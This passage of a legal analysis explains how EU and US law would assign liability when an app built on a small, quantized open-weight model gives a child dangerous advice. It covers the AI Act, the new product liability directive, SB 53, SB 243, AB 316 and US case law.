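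A business or public body breaks the ban only if it uses a system in order to make the forbidden material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people using AI for personal purposes, so criminal law applies to someone who makes such an image at home. The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small companies.

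The ban applies to AI systems, so it is less clear how it treats an image model released as bare weights. The lawmakers say corrective measures should take account of how a provider releases a system, and give open-source releases as an example. This suggests they expected some open releases to fall under the ban. If a user can remove the developer's filter by deleting one line of code, the developer has only a weak argument that the user has made a significant technical change.

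The ban has little effect on small text models. It covers images, video, audio and similar material, so the written role-play that UpGuard found would probably fall outside it.

### Product liability in the EU

The AI Act sets duties for companies but doesn't provide compensation for people they harm. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) does, for products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product. Injured people have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury, but not that anyone was careless.

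The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product it sells, the company is liable for the software's defects, and the person who wrote it is not. The homework company therefore couldn't avoid a claim by pointing out that its model came free from a volunteer.

The position of Meta and Google is harder to predict than that of volunteers. According to the recitals of the *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which explain its aims, putting open-source software on a public repository doesn't count as commercial supply unless it happens in the course of a commercial activity. Supplying software in exchange for personal data generally counts. Under the directive, commercial supply can also be free of charge. A court might decide that a company that gives away weights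 to win customers for its cloud service is acting commercially, and a download page that requires contact details would strengthen that argument.

If a developer supplies a model commercially, it can be liable alongside the integrator when a defect in the model makes the app defective. It can defend itself by proving that the fault lay in the app's design, or that the defect probably arose after the developer released the weights. A quantized copy that refuses less often than the original would support the second defence.

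Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. This could apply to a business that sells models with their refusals removed. A hobbyist who gives such a model away would probably be exempt, so the integrator would be responsible for the hobbyist's changes.

A court deciding whether a product is defective considers how people can be expected to use it and the particular needs of its intended users. An app for children therefore has to be safer than a tool for chemists built on the same model. The court also considers whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. This matters to sellers of guard models because every guard misses some harmful text, although the court has to weigh such a failure with all the other circumstances.

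A company that can still update its app remains responsible for failing to provide safety updates. If researchers publish a reliable jailbreak in March and the homework company hasn't fixed it by September, the company can't defend itself by saying that nobody knew about the problem when it sold the app. The state of scientific knowledge can be a defence only if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. Now that researchers have published tests of quantized models, a company would struggle to argue that nobody could have known a 4-bit copy might stop refusing harmful requests.

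The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of private data. It would cover a false accusation like the one against Senator Blackburn only if the accusation led to one of these harms. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and presumes that the product was defective if the company fails to comply. The court can also presume a defect if one is likely but the case is too technical for the claimant to prove fully. A company cannot use its terms to exclude liability to the injured person, but the Llama indemnity could still affect which company ends up paying.

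A major uncertainty is whether a bad answer counts as a defect. The recitals say that information isn't a product and that the rules don't apply to the content of an e-book. In *Krone* (2021), a case under the previous directive, a newspaper published advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader was injured. The Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product. An app maker could argue that a chatbot's reply is information too. The opposing argument is probably stronger, because the homework company sells a program that writes the reply, and missing filters and weakened refusals are faults in that program. No court has decided this question under the new directive.

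### Laws for large developers and chatbot operators in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier models, which it defines as general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also applies to developers above that revenue level and requires them to report incidents within 72 hours.

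Meta is big enough to fall under both laws, but neither would require it to check how a small model answers a child. Llama 3.2 3B used only about 1/580 of the training compute at which SB 53 starts to cover a model. SB 53's framework also deals with catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

California's SB 243 regulates the company that offers a companion chatbot, meaning one that can meet people's social needs and keep up a relationship over several conversations. The law applies regardless of the model's size. The company must have and publish a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users at risk to crisis services.

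If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that the chatbot is AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexual images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. An injured person can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

SB 243 would now apply to an app like Chai if it offered companions in California, even if someone else made the model and it ran on the user's phone. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. An offline app would have to count those referrals and send the operator the total, which it could do without sending the conversations.

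The homework helper probably isn't a companion chatbot, because it explains schoolwork and doesn't build a relationship. That could change if the company added a friendly character that remembered a pupil's worries from one evening to the next.

Under California's AB 316, also in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm can't argue that the AI caused it autonomously. They can still dispute what caused the injury, argue that it was unforeseeable or blame another party. The law does not create a new right to sue.

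### What remains for US courts

Most other claims over a small model fall under older law. In a negligence case, the family has to show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. A developer's responsible-use guide isn't binding, but it could be useful evidence, because a lawyer can ask why the company ignored advice to filter the model's outputs.

In a strict product-liability case, the family must prove that a product was defective, but not that anyone was careless. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court, applying California law, held that the ideas in the book were not a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims to proceed where they concerned the design of a chatbot app rather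 than the ideas it expressed. The judge also allowed a claim that Google had supplied a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no final ruling on either point.

In California, a company that supplies a defect-free component generally isn't liable for someone else's badly designed product unless the supplier took a substantial part in the design. This rule would help a developer who published the weights and had no contact with the integrator. It would help less if the model itself was defective, for instance because it readily gave dangerous advice before anyone altered it.

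App stores and model hubs may also rely on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from many claims over content that other people provide. The homework company would have a harder time using it because its own app generated the reply.

### A harmful reply in Germany and California

Suppose a twelve-year-old asks the homework helper for an experiment with cleaning products. The reply suggests mixing bleach and ammonia without any warning, and the child needs hospital treatment for damaged lungs. The company used a stranger's 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B without testing its refusals or adding an output filter.

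If the company is German and first released the app after the new rules took effect, the parents would probably sue it as the manufacturer. In October, Germany's parliament passed the law implementing the directive, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The law covers apps released from 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). The parents would argue that a homework app for this age group should not give such an answer. The company could respond that the reply was only information, but it couldn't reduce its liability to the child by blaming the person who converted the model. A court could reduce the payment if the child was partly at fault, taking into account whether a child of that age could understand the danger, as German law requires.

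The parents could also bring an ordinary negligence claim under section 823 of the German Civil Code. German courts expect manufacturers to monitor their products for dangers after a sale, which is difficult for a company that never sees its users' conversations. If the company had released the app before 9 December, the parents might have to rely mainly on this claim, because the older product-liability law did not settle whether software counts as a product.

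In California, negligence would probably be the parents' safer claim, since it doesn't depend on whether an app is a product. They could point to the missing filter, the untested copy and the age of the users. They would probably add a design defect claim and cite *Garcia*, while the company would cite *Winter*. AB 316 would prevent the company from arguing in its defense that the model caused the harm autonomously. SB 53 wouldn't apply, and SB 243 probably wouldn't either.

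The parents would have a weaker case against the other parties:

| Party | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Possibly liable if it supplied the weights commercially and the original model was defective | Possibly liable for negligence or a defective component, but it can blame the conversion or the app's design |
| The person who converted the model | Probably exempt from the directive if a hobbyist | A negligence claim is possible, if the parents can find the person |
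| The app store | Unlikely to be liable, because the parents can identify a German manufacturer | May claim protection under Section 230 |
| The model hub | Unlikely to be liable for the app, which it neither made nor sold | May claim protection under Section 230 |

If the company were outside the EU and had no importer or representative there, the app store could become liable in Germany. This could happen if customers would reasonably think the app came from the store itself, and the store did not, within a month of the parents' request, name either a responsible company in the EU or whoever supplied it with the app.

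The parents might also win their case against a two-person company that has no money or insurance. In Germany, they could then claim the full amount from Meta if the court had also found Meta liable under the directive. In California, if Meta were found negligent, they could recover all the hospital costs from it, but only its share of the compensation for pain and suffering.
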